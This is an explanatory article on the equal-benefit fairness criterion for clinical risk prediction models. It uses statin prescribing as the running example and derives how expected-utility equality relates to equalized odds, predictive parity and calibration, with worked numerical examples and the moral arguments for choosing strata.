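# Equal benefit as a fairness criterion for clinical risk prediction models

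## Risk models, clinical decisions and the origin of equal benefit

Equal benefit is a fairness criterion for clinical risk prediction models, which estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a disease. It applies to the clinical policy built on a model, the rule that turns a risk estimate into an action. A policy meets the criterion when it does as much good, on average, for one group of patients as for another, where the groups differ in a sensitive attribute such as race, sex or age. Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018) named the idea in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, and Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) expressed it as a formula in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*. Researchers more often compare a model's accuracy across groups, which is easier to measure than benefit, and much of the literature on equal benefit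 examines when accuracy can be used as a substitute for it.

### From a risk estimate to a prescription

Statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, are a convenient example because doctors already prescribe them based on calculated risk. In the United States, doctors can calculate this risk with the PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association developed in 2023. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* (Krishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs as age, two cholesterol measurements, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and current medication. Women and men have separate equations. Unlike the older pooled cohort equations, PREVENT does not use race. For statin decisions, the output is the probability of a heart attack or stroke within ten years.

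To use a predicted risk in deciding whom to treat, someone has to choose a threshold above which treatment makes sense. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the choice should rest on medical grounds, by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of unnecessary treatment. Each threshold implies a relative weight for these harms. At 10%, doctors accept treating up to nine people who would have stayed well for every one who would otherwise have had a heart attack or stroke. At 5%, they accept up to nineteen.

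Medical bodies recommend different treatment thresholds. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) replaced a 2018 guideline in March. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, it says doctors should start lipid-lowering treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, and may reasonably start it between 3% and 5% after discussing it with the patient. In England, NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises doctors to offer a statin at 10%, using a different calculator, QRISK3. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Final Recommendation Statement* also sets the threshold at 10%, with statins offered selectively from 7.5%. Some of the variation comes from the calculators, so a threshold can only be interpreted together with the model that produced the estimate. PREVENT estimates run about 40%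 to 50% below those of the pooled cohort equations, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), so a cut-off of 3% on PREVENT selects about as many American adults as 5% did on the older equations.

The doctor and the patient still decide whether to start a statin. Khan and Eaton describe calculating the risk, adjusting it for factors the equations leave out, such as a family history of early heart disease, and then scanning the coronary arteries for calcium if doubt remains. Under NICE's guidance, patients may decline a statin, and doctors should not rule one out because the risk is below 10% if the patient has an informed preference for taking it. Analyses of fairness usually leave out this conversation and assume that everyone at or above the threshold gets the drug and nobody else does.

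### Counting errors and weighing results

Suppose we apply such a rule, with a 10% threshold, to 1,000 people. The counts below are invented, and the outcomes are what would happen if nobody took a statin.

| | At or above threshold | Below threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or stroke within ten years | 70 true positives | 30 false negatives | 100 |
| No heart attack or stroke | 180 false positives | 720 true negatives | 900 |
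| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, written π, is the share of the group that has or will have the outcome, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the rule selects for treatment, here 180 of 900, or 20%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the rule misses, here 30 of 100, or 30%. Medical papers often give the complements of these rates, sensitivity (1 − FNR, here 70%) and specificity (1 − FPR, here 80%). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the people selected who would have had a heart attack or stroke, here 70 of 250, or 28%.

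A model is well calibrated if, among people with an estimate of 10%, about one in ten goes on to have the outcome. Calibration matters a great deal when doctors use a fixed threshold. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every estimate by 100 would not change the ranking of patients or the usual measures of how well a model separates high risk from low. But no patient would then reach the threshold. A model can also be well calibrated in a large population and perform less well in parts of it. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, a study of 542,848 adults, found good calibration overall but uneven performance among the Asian ethnic groups.

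Expected utility measures how much good the policy does, which none of these quantities do. It is the average value of the possible results for patients, each weighted by its probability. The British Heart Foundation's *NICE recommends statins should be a choice for more people* reports NICE figures that illustrate the calculation. If 1,000 people with a ten-year risk of 5% take a statin, about 20 of them avoid heart disease or a stroke because of it. The number is 40 at 10% risk and around 70 at 20%.

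If an avoided event is worth 1, ten years of tablets and side effects might count as a loss of 0.03 per person. If statins also prevent about 40% of events, someone at 10% risk gains 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01 on average from taking the drug, while someone at 5% risk loses 0.01. In the table, the policy then spares 28 of the 70 true positives, and subtracting a burden of 7.5 across the 250 people treated leaves a net gain of 20.5 per 1,000. Giving everyone a statin would spare 40 people but impose a burden of 30, for a net gain of only 10. The 0.03 is made up, and a patient who hates taking tablets might put it far higher.

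### The statistical fairness criteria

Before anyone wrote about equal benefit in medicine, computer scientists and statisticians had defined fairness through the cells of such a table. Five criteria recur:

- Equalized odds: the groups have the same FPR and the same FNR.
- Equality of opportunity: the groups have the same FNR, so that people who will have the outcome are equally likely to reach the threshold.
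- Demographic parity: the same share of each group reaches the threshold, whatever happens to its members later.
- Predictive parity: the groups have the same PPV.
- Calibration within groups: predicted risk matches observed frequency in each group taken separately.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equality of opportunity to replace demographic parity, which they considered seriously flawed. If a higher percentage of men than women will have heart attacks, a perfect predictor selects a higher percentage of men, which violates demographic parity. The criterion also allows careful selection in one group and careless selection in another, as long as the percentages selected are equal. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, report that health researchers rarely use demographic parity because many diseases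 are more common in some groups than others.

The case for calibration within groups is that, without it, a decision-maker has a reason to treat equal scores unequally (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*). If women with an estimate of 10% had events 15% of the time and men with the same estimate only 8% of the time, a sensible doctor would interpret the estimate differently for each sex.

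These criteria conflict as soon as prevalence differs between groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ties four of the quantities together in one equation:

FPR = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from the definitions of its terms. The true positives make up a share π(1 − FNR) of the group, multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV converts them into false positives, and dividing by 1 − π gives the FPR, the false positives as a share of the people without the outcome. A second group of 1,000 with a prevalence of 5% and the same error rates as in the table would have 35 true positives and 190 false positives, so its PPV would be about 16%, against 28% in the original group. The two groups would therefore satisfy equalized odds but not predictive parity. Raising the second group's PPV to 28% while keeping its FNR at 30% would mean reducing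 its false positives to 90, an FPR of about 9.5%, which would violate equalized odds.

Chouldechova wrote about criminal justice, where this conflict had just become a public dispute. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, biased because black defendants who did not reoffend received high-risk scores nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The company behind the tool replied that its scores satisfied predictive parity. Both sides had their numbers right. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so scores that satisfied predictive parity could not also have equal error rates.

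The risk of heart disease also differs between groups. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, followed 361,778 primary care patients and found that the risk of new cardiovascular disease differed significantly by race and ethnicity. Krishnan and colleagues calculate that a man with average risk factors reaches a 5% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease (including heart failure) at 57, and a woman at 63.

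Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a risk score can be calibrated within groups and have equal average values across groups, both among people with the outcome and among people without it, only if prediction is perfect or prevalence is equal. They also prove that a score can come close to meeting all these conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or prevalence is close to equal.

### The three principles of Rajkomar and colleagues

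Rajkomar and colleagues, from Google and two American universities, brought this debate to medical readers in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They started from distributive justice, the part of ethics that deals with how benefits and burdens should be shared among people, and identified patient outcomes, the model's performance, and the allocation of resources as three things that a fair model might make equal.

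Equal performance covers several of the criteria above, and the choice among them depends on which errors cause harm. The authors give the example of a hypothetical alarm that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to need intensive care. If the developers trained it on too few African American patients, it might miss more of those who need intensive care, and equal sensitivity (also called equality of opportunity) would be the property to check. Equal specificity matters more where a false alarm leads to something harmful, such as an unnecessary biopsy. If alarms for one group are wrong more often, staff may learn to ignore that group's alarms, which is a reason to want equal PPV.

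Equal allocation is demographic parity, possibly adjusted for differences in illness. A case based on work at University of Chicago Medicine illustrates it. A hospital wants to predict which patients could go home soonest, so that its few case managers can clear away delays for them. Postcodes in poor or predominantly African American neighbourhoods predict longer stays, so using the model, even if it is accurate, could direct case managers towards patients from richer, mostly white areas. Equal allocation can also help when the records reflect past bias. If doctors sent too few African American women with chest pain for cardiac catheterization, a procedure to examine the heart's arteries, a model that correctly predicts those decisions will repeat the bias.

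Equal benefit comes from the principle of equal outcomes, the general idea that using a model should benefit the health of different groups equally. Rajkomar and colleagues cite a 2014 article by Cohen and colleagues on the legal and ethical concerns of predictive analytics for this idea, and split it into two forms. The weak form, equal benefit, requires the groups to benefit similarly from the model. The strong form, equalized outcomes, requires every group to benefit and any existing gap in outcomes to shrink.

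Suppose that, per 1,000 people, 100 in one group and 150 in another would have a heart attack or stroke. A statin policy that prevents 20 events in each group gives equal benefit but leaves the gap at 50. A policy that prevents 20 in the first group and 40 in the second cuts the gap to 30, but the benefits are unequal. Equalized outcomes is therefore the more ambitious aim, but it is not simply equal benefit plus a further condition, because closing the gap in the number of events requires a larger benefit for the group that starts out worse. The word "similarly" also doesn't specify whether benefits should be compared by number or by proportion. A policy that prevented a fifth of the events in each group would prevent 20 and 30, which is equal in proportion but not in number.

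Rajkomar and colleagues called equal outcomes "the most critical aspect of fairness", but gave most of their technical discussion to performance and allocation because these can be studied beforehand. It may be hard to know in advance, they wrote, whether a well-meant intervention not tailored to a particular group will help or harm that group disproportionately. Hardt and colleagues had described their own criteria as "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the predictions, the outcomes and the sensitive attribute. A hospital has all three in its past records, so it can compute the error rates before using the model on patients. The table of counts above relies on the same kind of data. It includes the 70 true positives but not the 28 whom the statin spares, because that number has to come from evidence about the treatment.

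The paper treats accuracy as a temporary substitute for outcomes. It warns that equal performance may not lead to equal outcomes, and recommends measuring accuracy and allocation by group during development, reviewing before launch whether the model promotes equal outcomes, and then monitoring what happens to patients, possibly through a formal trial in which sites adopt the model at staggered dates. Later work has not always included outcomes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, for example, divides fairness in health care into only equal allocation and equal performance. Pfohl and colleagues instead started from equal benefit, with expected utility as the quantity to equalize.

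## Equal expected utility written as a formula

According to Pfohl and colleagues, a fair risk prediction model should contribute to a clinical policy that maximizes total utility, and the utility patients receive should not depend on a sensitive attribute. Their first equation expresses only the second aim. A policy that did equally little for everyone would satisfy it, so the equation makes sense only alongside the first aim.

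Rajkomar and colleagues asked that groups benefit "similarly". To write this as a formula, one has to decide what should be equal. Pfohl and colleagues mention three possibilities: the whole distribution of utility, its average in each group, and its average within chosen parts of the population, which they call strata.

### Distributions, averages and strata

Requiring the same distribution of utility is stricter than requiring the same average. If 3% of men get the worst possible result, 3% of women must too, and the same applies to every other level of utility. Two groups can have equal averages even when their results are spread quite differently.

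Suppose a patient scores 1 if the policy makes the right decision, 0.8 if it gives them statins they did not need, and 0 if it misses a coming heart attack. Among 100 men, the policy misses ten heart attacks and gets everyone else right, for an average of 0.90. Among 100 women, it misses no heart attacks but prescribes unneeded statins to 50, which also gives an average of 0.90. Yet ten men score 0, while no woman scores below 0.8. Calling this fair means accepting that unneeded statins for five people are as bad as a missed heart attack for one. The scores already contain that exchange rate, but some people would accept it when comparing results for a single patient and still object to adding up small burdens across many patients.

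The two requirements are equivalent when utility can take only two values, because the average then determines the share of people at each value. Heidari, Loi and colleagues (2018) use this fact in a proof about equal accuracy in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*. They also imagine an invasive examination where the right decision is worth 1 to the patient and either kind of mistake is worth −1, so equal averages would be enough. With statins, the two kinds of mistake have different utilities, so there are three values, and groups with equal averages can still have different distributions of utility. Equal averages are enough again if we look separately at people who would and would not have the outcome, as Pfohl and colleagues go on to do.

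Pfohl and colleagues say that, depending on the clinical context, it can be appropriate to require equal benefit within parts of the population, or strata. For example, a hospital might compare men and women within age bands. Suppose that average utility is 0.95 for younger patients and 0.85 for older ones, and that sex makes no difference within either band. If half of the men and 70% of the women are older, the overall averages are 0.90 for men and 0.88 for women, so the policy gives equal benefit within each age band but not overall. Equality within strata guarantees equality overall only if the groups are spread across the strata in the same proportions. A policy can also give equal benefit overall but not within age bands, if a disadvantage for younger women cancels out an advantage for older women.

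Choosing the strata is therefore a moral decision about which differences between groups to accept. Pfohl and colleagues credit the idea of strata to Heidari and colleagues, who took it from economists' models of equality of opportunity. These models divide what affects a person's life into circumstances, such as the family they were born into, and "effort", which covers everything society may hold them accountable for. People with the same effort should face the same distribution of utility, whatever their circumstances. Heidari and colleagues leave it to experts and the people affected to decide which features count as effort. They require the whole distribution of utility to match within each stratum, whereas Pfohl and colleagues require only equal averages.

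The word "effort" doesn't suit patients well. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) describes the strata in a way that fits medicine more naturally, as separating people with different moral claims to benefit, which might come from need, merit or deservingness. The choice of strata can have large effects. If more men than women smoke, and smokers do worse under a policy, comparing the sexes separately among smokers and non-smokers doesn't count the resulting overall disadvantage for men as unfair. Comparing racial groups within income bands would likewise exclude any disadvantage that comes from one group being poorer, which many people would consider part of the unfairness.

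### The equation for equal benefit

Some notation is needed to state the requirement exactly. Let x stand for a patient's recorded characteristics, y for the outcome (1 if it occurs and 0 if not), and A for the sensitive attribute, whose possible values are the groups a₁, a₂ and so on. The model's risk estimate for a patient with characteristics x in group a is h(x, a). V is the utility that results from a given estimate and outcome, and D₁ to D_K are the strata. With E for an average, equation 1 of Pfohl and colleagues is, in slightly simplified notation:

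E[V(h(x, aᵢ), y) | Dₖ, A = aᵢ] = E[V(h(x, aⱼ), y) | Dₖ, A = aⱼ]

The equality must hold for every pair of groups in every stratum. The conditions after the vertical bar determine whose results we average. The left side averages over members of group aᵢ in stratum Dₖ, and the right side over members of group aⱼ in the same stratum. The group also appears inside h because a model may use the sensitive attribute as an input. PREVENT, for example, has separate equations for women and men, so the left side would be the average utility of women whose doctors use the women's equation, and the right side the average utility of men whose doctors use the men's.

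A different comparison would keep the patients the same and change only the equation, for example by asking how women would fare if their doctors used the men's equation. This comparison can disagree with equation 1. Suppose women average a utility of 0.93 with their own equation and 0.91 with the men's, while men average 0.90 with theirs. Women have no reason to want the men's equation, but the policy still fails equation 1 because men average less than women. Judging a policy by whether one group would prefer another's treatment is closer to a criterion called envy-freeness, which *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* treats as distinct from comparing average utilities.

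Later in their paper, Pfohl and colleagues use a separate criterion, individual equalized counterfactual odds, to ask what would change for an individual patient in a different group. It requires the model to make the same prediction for a patient and for a hypothetical version of that patient with a different sensitive attribute, if the outcome would be the same for both. The hypothetical patient's medical record may also differ, since sex or race can affect much of what is in it. Working out those differences requires a causal model, and Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that one generally cannot tell from past records alone whether a prediction model meets the criterion. Equation 1 avoids this difficulty because it compares groups of actual patients.

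If a single stratum contains everyone, equation 1 reduces to equal average utility overall. Two groups a and b then have equal benefit when EU(a) = EU(b), where EU is a group's average utility. If there is more than one stratum, the groups' average utilities are compared within each stratum.

### Putting a cost on each error

Equation 1 works with any measure of utility, so it has no connection with accuracy until someone specifies V. Pfohl and colleagues do so by starting from a perfect score of 1 and subtracting a cost for each type of error. If T is the treatment threshold and Y the outcome, their equation 2 is:

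V = 1 − α₀ · P(h ≥ T | Y = 0) · P(Y = 0 | x, a) − α₁ · P(h < T | Y = 1) · P(Y = 1 | x, a)

The first subtracted term covers false positives. It multiplies the harm of a false positive, α₀, by the rate at which the policy selects people without the outcome and by the patient's own chance of not having the outcome. The second does the same for false negatives, with harm α₁. Both α₀ and α₁ are positive and small enough to keep V between 0 and 1. For statins, α₀ would represent the side effects and inconvenience of unneeded tablets, and α₁ the harm of a heart attack or stroke in someone the policy left untreated.

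Under this formula, every patient has the highest expected utility when prediction is perfect. The authors defend this as a reasonable description of models that predict adverse events, because underestimating risk leaves disease without proper management and overestimating it exposes people to the costs and side effects of unnecessary treatment. They also call the formula an oversimplification that leaves out, among other things, patients' preferences and differences in how well treatment works.

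*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* takes a more general approach and chooses a value for each cell of the table of true and false positives and negatives. Equation 2 corresponds to a value of 1 for both kinds of correct decision, 1 − α₀ for a false positive and 1 − α₁ for a false negative. Other choices can be just as sensible. The paper's example is a cancer drug that cures everyone but causes serious side effects in some patients. Over the following year, a patient loses no healthy life if the drug works without side effects, 0.8 years if it causes them, and 0.4 years without the drug. Patients prone to side effects are therefore better off untreated, but they still lose 0.4 years when the doctor correctly withholds the drug. A group with more such patients would do worse on average even if prediction were perfect. Equation 2 rules this out because it gives both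 kinds of correct decision the same value.

Equation 2 also uses the same α₀ and α₁ for every group, so an unneeded course of statins counts equally for a man and a woman. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* notes that these values could instead vary by group. It refers to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that the same resources do not always enable different people to do and be the same things.

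The two costs also determine which threshold produces the most utility when a model is well calibrated. Treating a patient with risk p has an expected cost of α₀(1 − p), because the treatment may be unnecessary, and not treating has an expected cost of α₁p. These are equal at the best threshold, written t*:

t* = α₀ / (α₀ + α₁)

For example, the 10% threshold for statins is best if α₁ is nine times α₀. Equation 1 applies to any threshold a hospital has chosen, not only t*.

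### The average for a group

Equation 2 describes one patient whose outcome is still unknown. To compare groups, we need each group's average utility. Once the outcomes are known, every true positive and true negative has a utility of 1, every false positive has 1 − α₀, and every false negative has 1 − α₁. A group's average utility is therefore 1, minus α₀ times the share of its members who are false positives, minus α₁ times the share who are false negatives.

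Prevalence and the error rates give us those shares: false positives make up FPR·(1 − π) of the group, and false negatives make up FNR·π. The average utility of the group is:

EU = 1 − α₀·FPR·(1 − π) − α₁·FNR·π

The values of π, FPR and FNR must all be specific to the group. In equation 2 as Pfohl and colleagues wrote it, the patient's chance of having the outcome depends on their group, but the error rates depend only on the outcome. If the equation is read literally, these are the error rates for the whole population, and equation 1 could then miss the kind of unfairness it should detect.

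If two groups of the same size both have a prevalence of 10% and an FPR of 20%, and the policy misses 10% of cases in one group and 50% in the other, the FNR for the whole population is 30%. With α₀ = 0.2 and α₁ = 1, using that rate for everyone would give both groups an average utility of 0.934. Using each group's own rate gives 0.954 and 0.914, a difference of 40 missed cases per 1,000 people. The paper's link between equation 1 and equalized odds also depends on comparing error rates between groups, so equation 1 is presumably meant to use separate rates.

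Groups with identical error rates can still have different average utilities. In the next example, the costs are the same as before and both groups have an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 30%, but prevalence is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. Group B has the same counts as the table of 1,000 people in the previous section.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A (π = 0.2) | Group B (π = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 200 | 100 |
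| False positives | 160 | 180 |
| False negatives | 60 | 30 |
| Utility lost to false positives, at 0.2 each | 32 | 36 |
| Utility lost to false negatives, at 1 each | 60 | 30 |
| Average utility | 0.908 | 0.934 |

Group A has slightly fewer false positives because more of its members have the outcome, but it has twice as many missed cases, and each missed case reduces utility five times as much as a false positive. The policy satisfies equalized odds but fails overall equal benefit by 0.026 per person. If developers improved predictions only for group A and kept its FPR at 20%, they would have to reduce its FNR from 30% to 17% to close the gap, which would lower its missed cases from 60 to 34 per 1,000.

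Doubling both costs would double the gap, but no choice of scale would remove it. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* points out that adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not affect whether two groups have equal expected utility. That depends on the ratio of α₀ to α₁ and on each group's prevalence and error rates.

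The group with the higher prevalence does not always have the lower average utility. When error rates are the same in both groups, replacing a person without the outcome with one who has it adds α₁·FNR to the expected loss and removes α₀·FPR. In the example, these amounts are 0.30 and 0.04, so higher prevalence lowers the average utility. Suppose the hospital lowers its threshold, so that the FPR rises to 50% and the FNR falls to 5% in both groups. The amounts become 0.05 and 0.10, and group A's average utility is now slightly higher, at 0.910 against 0.905 for group B.

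## When equal benefit means equal error rates

Equal benefit becomes equalized odds if we compare benefit separately among patients who will have the outcome and among those who will not. Pfohl and colleagues use this link to justify equal error rates as a fairness criterion for some clinical models. The derivation depends on a moral choice about which patients to compare with each other.

### From equal benefit to equalized odds

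With people who will not have the outcome, a policy can make only one kind of mistake, which is to treat them unnecessarily. Those it leaves untreated have a utility of 1, and those it treats have 1 − α₀, where α₀ is the cost of a false positive. The policy treats a share FPR of them, so their average utility is:

(1 − FPR) × 1 + FPR × (1 − α₀) = 1 − α₀·FPR

For people who will have the outcome, the only possible error is to miss them, which lowers a person's utility by α₁. The policy misses a fraction FNR of this group, so the group's average utility is 1 − α₁·FNR.

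For two groups, a and b, equal benefit among people without the outcome means that 1 − α₀·FPR(a) = 1 − α₀·FPR(b). If α₀ is above zero and the same in both groups, it cancels, leaving FPR(a) = FPR(b). In the same way, equal benefit among people with the outcome means that FNR(a) = FNR(b). Together these two equalities are equalized odds. The steps also work in reverse, so any policy that satisfies equalized odds gives the two groups equal benefit in both strata. Requiring equal benefit only among people with the outcome gives equality of opportunity.

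The harm assigned to each mistake cancels out, so the condition is the same whether a missed heart attack is five times or fifty times as bad as an unneeded course of statins. A hospital can therefore check for equal benefit in this form without deciding how bad either mistake is.

Equal benefit means equal error rates only if each type of error lowers utility by the same amount in every group. Suppose a missed heart attack lowers utility by 1 in one group and by 0.8 in another, perhaps because the second group lives closer to a hospital. With an FNR of 30% in both, average utility among people with the outcome is 0.70 in the first group and 0.76 in the second. Equal benefit at 0.70 would require raising the second group's FNR to 37.5%.

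*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* proves the link for any values assigned to true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A true positive can be worth less than a true negative, for example, which makes sense if treatment doesn't prevent every heart attack. Within each stratum, the proof requires only that treatment makes some difference to utility and that the values are the same for every group. Even if treatment harmed every true positive by the same amount, equal error rates would still give the groups equal average utility.

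Pfohl and colleagues define equalized odds at a specific threshold, so a model might satisfy it at 10% and violate it at 7.5%. Hardt and colleagues define it more broadly, requiring the prediction to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same outcome. The prediction can be the risk estimate itself. In that case, the estimates must have the same distribution in every group, both among people with the outcome and among people without it, so the error rates match at every threshold.

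### Why the link fails without the strata

A group's overall average utility combines the averages of the two strata, weighted by their size, so it also depends on the prevalence π. Under equalized odds, only π can differ between groups. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the gap in overall utility:

EU(a) − EU(b) = (π(a) − π(b)) × (α₀·FPR − α₁·FNR)

For groups A and B, this gives 0.1 × (0.04 − 0.30) = −0.026, the same gap found by counting errors. Lowering group A's FNR from 0.30 to 0.17 would close the gap. This reduction is the size of the gap divided by α₁·π(A), or 0.026 / 0.2 = 0.13. The policy would then no longer satisfy equalized odds.

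Equal benefit and equal error rates are compatible if prevalence is equal or if α₀·FPR equals α₁·FNR. When α₀ is 0.2 and α₁ is 1, the second condition requires the FPR to be five times the FNR. If lowering the threshold brings the FPR to 40% and the FNR to 8% in both groups, both have an average utility of 0.92. Compared with the original policy, group A gains 0.012 per person and group B loses 0.014, so a hospital that chose its threshold to satisfy both requirements would do so partly by making group B worse off.

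Prevalence often differs between groups. Among the hospital patients whose records Pfohl and colleagues studied, 24.5% of men and 16.7% of women stayed for at least seven days. With the original error rates and costs from the example, that difference alone would make men's average utility about 0.02 lower than women's, even though the policy satisfied equalized odds.

### Other strata and other criteria

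A hospital could also divide patients by whether they were selected for treatment. Among those selected, the share who are false positives is 1 − PPV, so their average utility is 1 − α₀(1 − PPV). Equal benefit among them therefore requires equal PPV, which is called predictive parity. Among those not selected, average utility depends in the same way on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share who do not have the outcome. Equal benefit in both strata gives predictive value parity, meaning equal PPV and equal NPV.

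The table applies these comparisons to groups A and B under the original policy. The costs and decisions are the same in every row.

| Patients compared | Average utility, group A | Average utility, group B | What equality would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.908 | 0.934 | Equal benefit overall |
| Without the outcome | 0.960 | 0.960 | Equal FPR |
| With the outcome | 0.700 | 0.700 | Equal FNR |
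| Selected for treatment | 0.893 | 0.856 | Equal PPV |
| Not selected | 0.914 | 0.960 | Equal NPV |

Group A does worse than, as well as, or better than group B, depending on the row. It does better among people selected for treatment because more of its selected members needed it, and worse among people not selected because more of its unselected members are missed cases.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest that equal predictive values, or calibration, may be more appropriate when staff can act on only a few alerts and may start to ignore them. Requiring equal benefit among patients with the same risk estimate gives a criterion close to calibration. If the utilities are the same in every group, it means that patients with the same estimate have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* points out that calibration within groups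 also requires this outcome rate to match the estimate. If 15% of both men and women with an estimate of 10% had heart attacks, the rates would be equal, but the model would underestimate the risk for both groups.

Demographic parity requires a different utility function. Suppose selection is worth 1 to everyone, whatever their outcome. A group's average utility is then the share of its members selected, so equal benefit overall means selecting the same share of each group. If selection is worth some other amount, the gap in average utility between groups is that amount multiplied by the difference in their selection rates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that if selection makes no difference to anyone's utility, equal benefit holds even when selection rates are unequal.

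These assumptions might suit the hospital case managers who clear away delays to discharge, since most patients would welcome their help. They suit many treatments badly. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* gives the example of a cancer drug whose side effects take away 0.8 years of healthy life. Someone with a 40% chance of avoiding them would expect to lose 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 years with the drug, more than the 0.4 they would lose without it. In the paper's example, a hospital gives the drug only to patients with a better than even chance of avoiding side effects, and members of a minority group meet that threshold less often. Demographic parity would push the hospital to treat more of the minority, including patients whom the drug harms on average.

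### The moral case for conditioning on the outcome

The algebra doesn't determine which strata a hospital should use. Heidari and colleagues offer a moral argument based on economic models of equality of opportunity, which separate people's circumstances from what they are accountable for. In the version associated with the philosopher John Rawls, people with the same ability and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects.

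To apply this to predictions, Heidari and colleagues compare the utility a person receives with the utility they ought to receive given what they are accountable for. They call the difference the person's advantage, and it comes from the model's errors. Suppose that applicants deserve a loan if they would repay it but not if they would default, and that getting a loan is worth 1. An applicant who would repay but is refused then has an advantage of −1, one who would default but gets a loan has an advantage of +1, and everyone else has an advantage of 0. Equality of opportunity requires people who deserve the same to have the same chances of each advantage, whatever their race or sex. Applicants who would repay must therefore have the same chance of refusal in every group, and applicants who would default must have the same chance of acceptance, which is the criterion called equalized odds.

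A false positive benefits the applicant in this example, whereas an unneeded statin leaves the patient worse off. The same criterion follows in both cases because each comparison is between people with the same outcome, for whom the error has the same value.

The argument assumes that the true outcome accurately represents what people are accountable for. Heidari and colleagues warn that the outcome may instead reflect past injustice, and say that anyone using equalized odds on these grounds should first examine the assumption carefully. They derive other criteria by changing this assumption. If everyone deserves the same, the result is demographic parity. If people are accountable for their predicted risk, and differences in outcome among people with equal risk are luck, the result is predictive value parity. Their example is drunk driving, which the law punishes according to the risk a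 driver takes, although only some drunk drivers crash.

They use this to reinterpret the proofs that equalized odds and predictive value parity generally conflict. The two criteria rest on different views of what people deserve, and usually at most one of these views is acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no moral reason to want both criteria to hold.

### Applying the argument to illness

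Patients mostly do not choose to become ill. Age, inherited risk and childhood poverty all affect whether someone has a heart attack, and patients are not responsible for any of them. If illness is a circumstance, the argument from accountability supports equal benefit overall, or perhaps within strata defined by something patients can control. It gives no reason to treat people with and without the outcome as separate strata.

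Under the original policy, group A has twice as many missed cases as group B because it has twice as much disease. The resulting loss of utility is unfair to group A by the standard of equal benefit overall, but not by that of equalized odds, even if the extra disease comes from poverty or discrimination.

Smoking and diet involve some choice, but that choice is hard to separate from people's circumstances. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) mentions critics who reject the distinction between choice and circumstance, and who might doubt that any feature is unaffected by oppression. A hospital that counted smoking as a choice would have to decide what to do about patients who grew up surrounded by smokers.

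*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020) models crime as a choice that people make partly in response to the rule used to judge them. It concludes that the rule should ignore demographic group, because using group membership would give different groups different incentives. This is a weak reason to ignore sex when prescribing statins, because a hospital's treatment threshold would lead few people to behave in ways that change their risk of a heart attack.

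A better medical argument for conditioning on the outcome is based on need. Someone who will have a heart attack has a claim to preventive treatment, and someone who won't has a claim to avoid its side effects. In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2024) propose that a decision rule is fair only if people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal results have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of group. This principle is compatible with many views of what justifies inequality. If need justifies it, and the outcome measures need well enough, the principle supports equalized odds.

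Need only partly justifies comparing groups separately for people with and without the outcome. It explains why we might compare people who will have a heart attack in one group with those who will in another. It doesn't explain why a hospital should disregard the much lower average utility of people with the outcome (0.70, against 0.96 for people without it) when one group contains twice as many of them, since greater need is usually a reason to do more for someone. The outcome is also a crude measure of need because it puts a mild heart attack in the same stratum as a fatal one.

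Another difficulty is that doctors must decide whether to treat before anyone knows the outcome. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal odds make sense only when the outcome is known. His example is a caving trip that is unsafe for people over six feet tall. If the organisers know who is short enough but have too few places, a fair lottery gives every man and woman who qualifies the same chance of exclusion. If they can only estimate height from stride length, they can't hold this lottery because they don't know who qualifies.

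In Long's second example, 20% of the Bs a teacher gives are wrong because they go to papers that deserve an A. One class has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the other class has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first class, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in the second, of which 4 are wrong. So 10% of the papers that deserve an A get a B in the first class, compared with 40% in the second. Long argues that a student in the second class with a wrong B still has no reason to wish they had been in the first, because the teacher used the same standard in both and a B was equally likely to be wrong.

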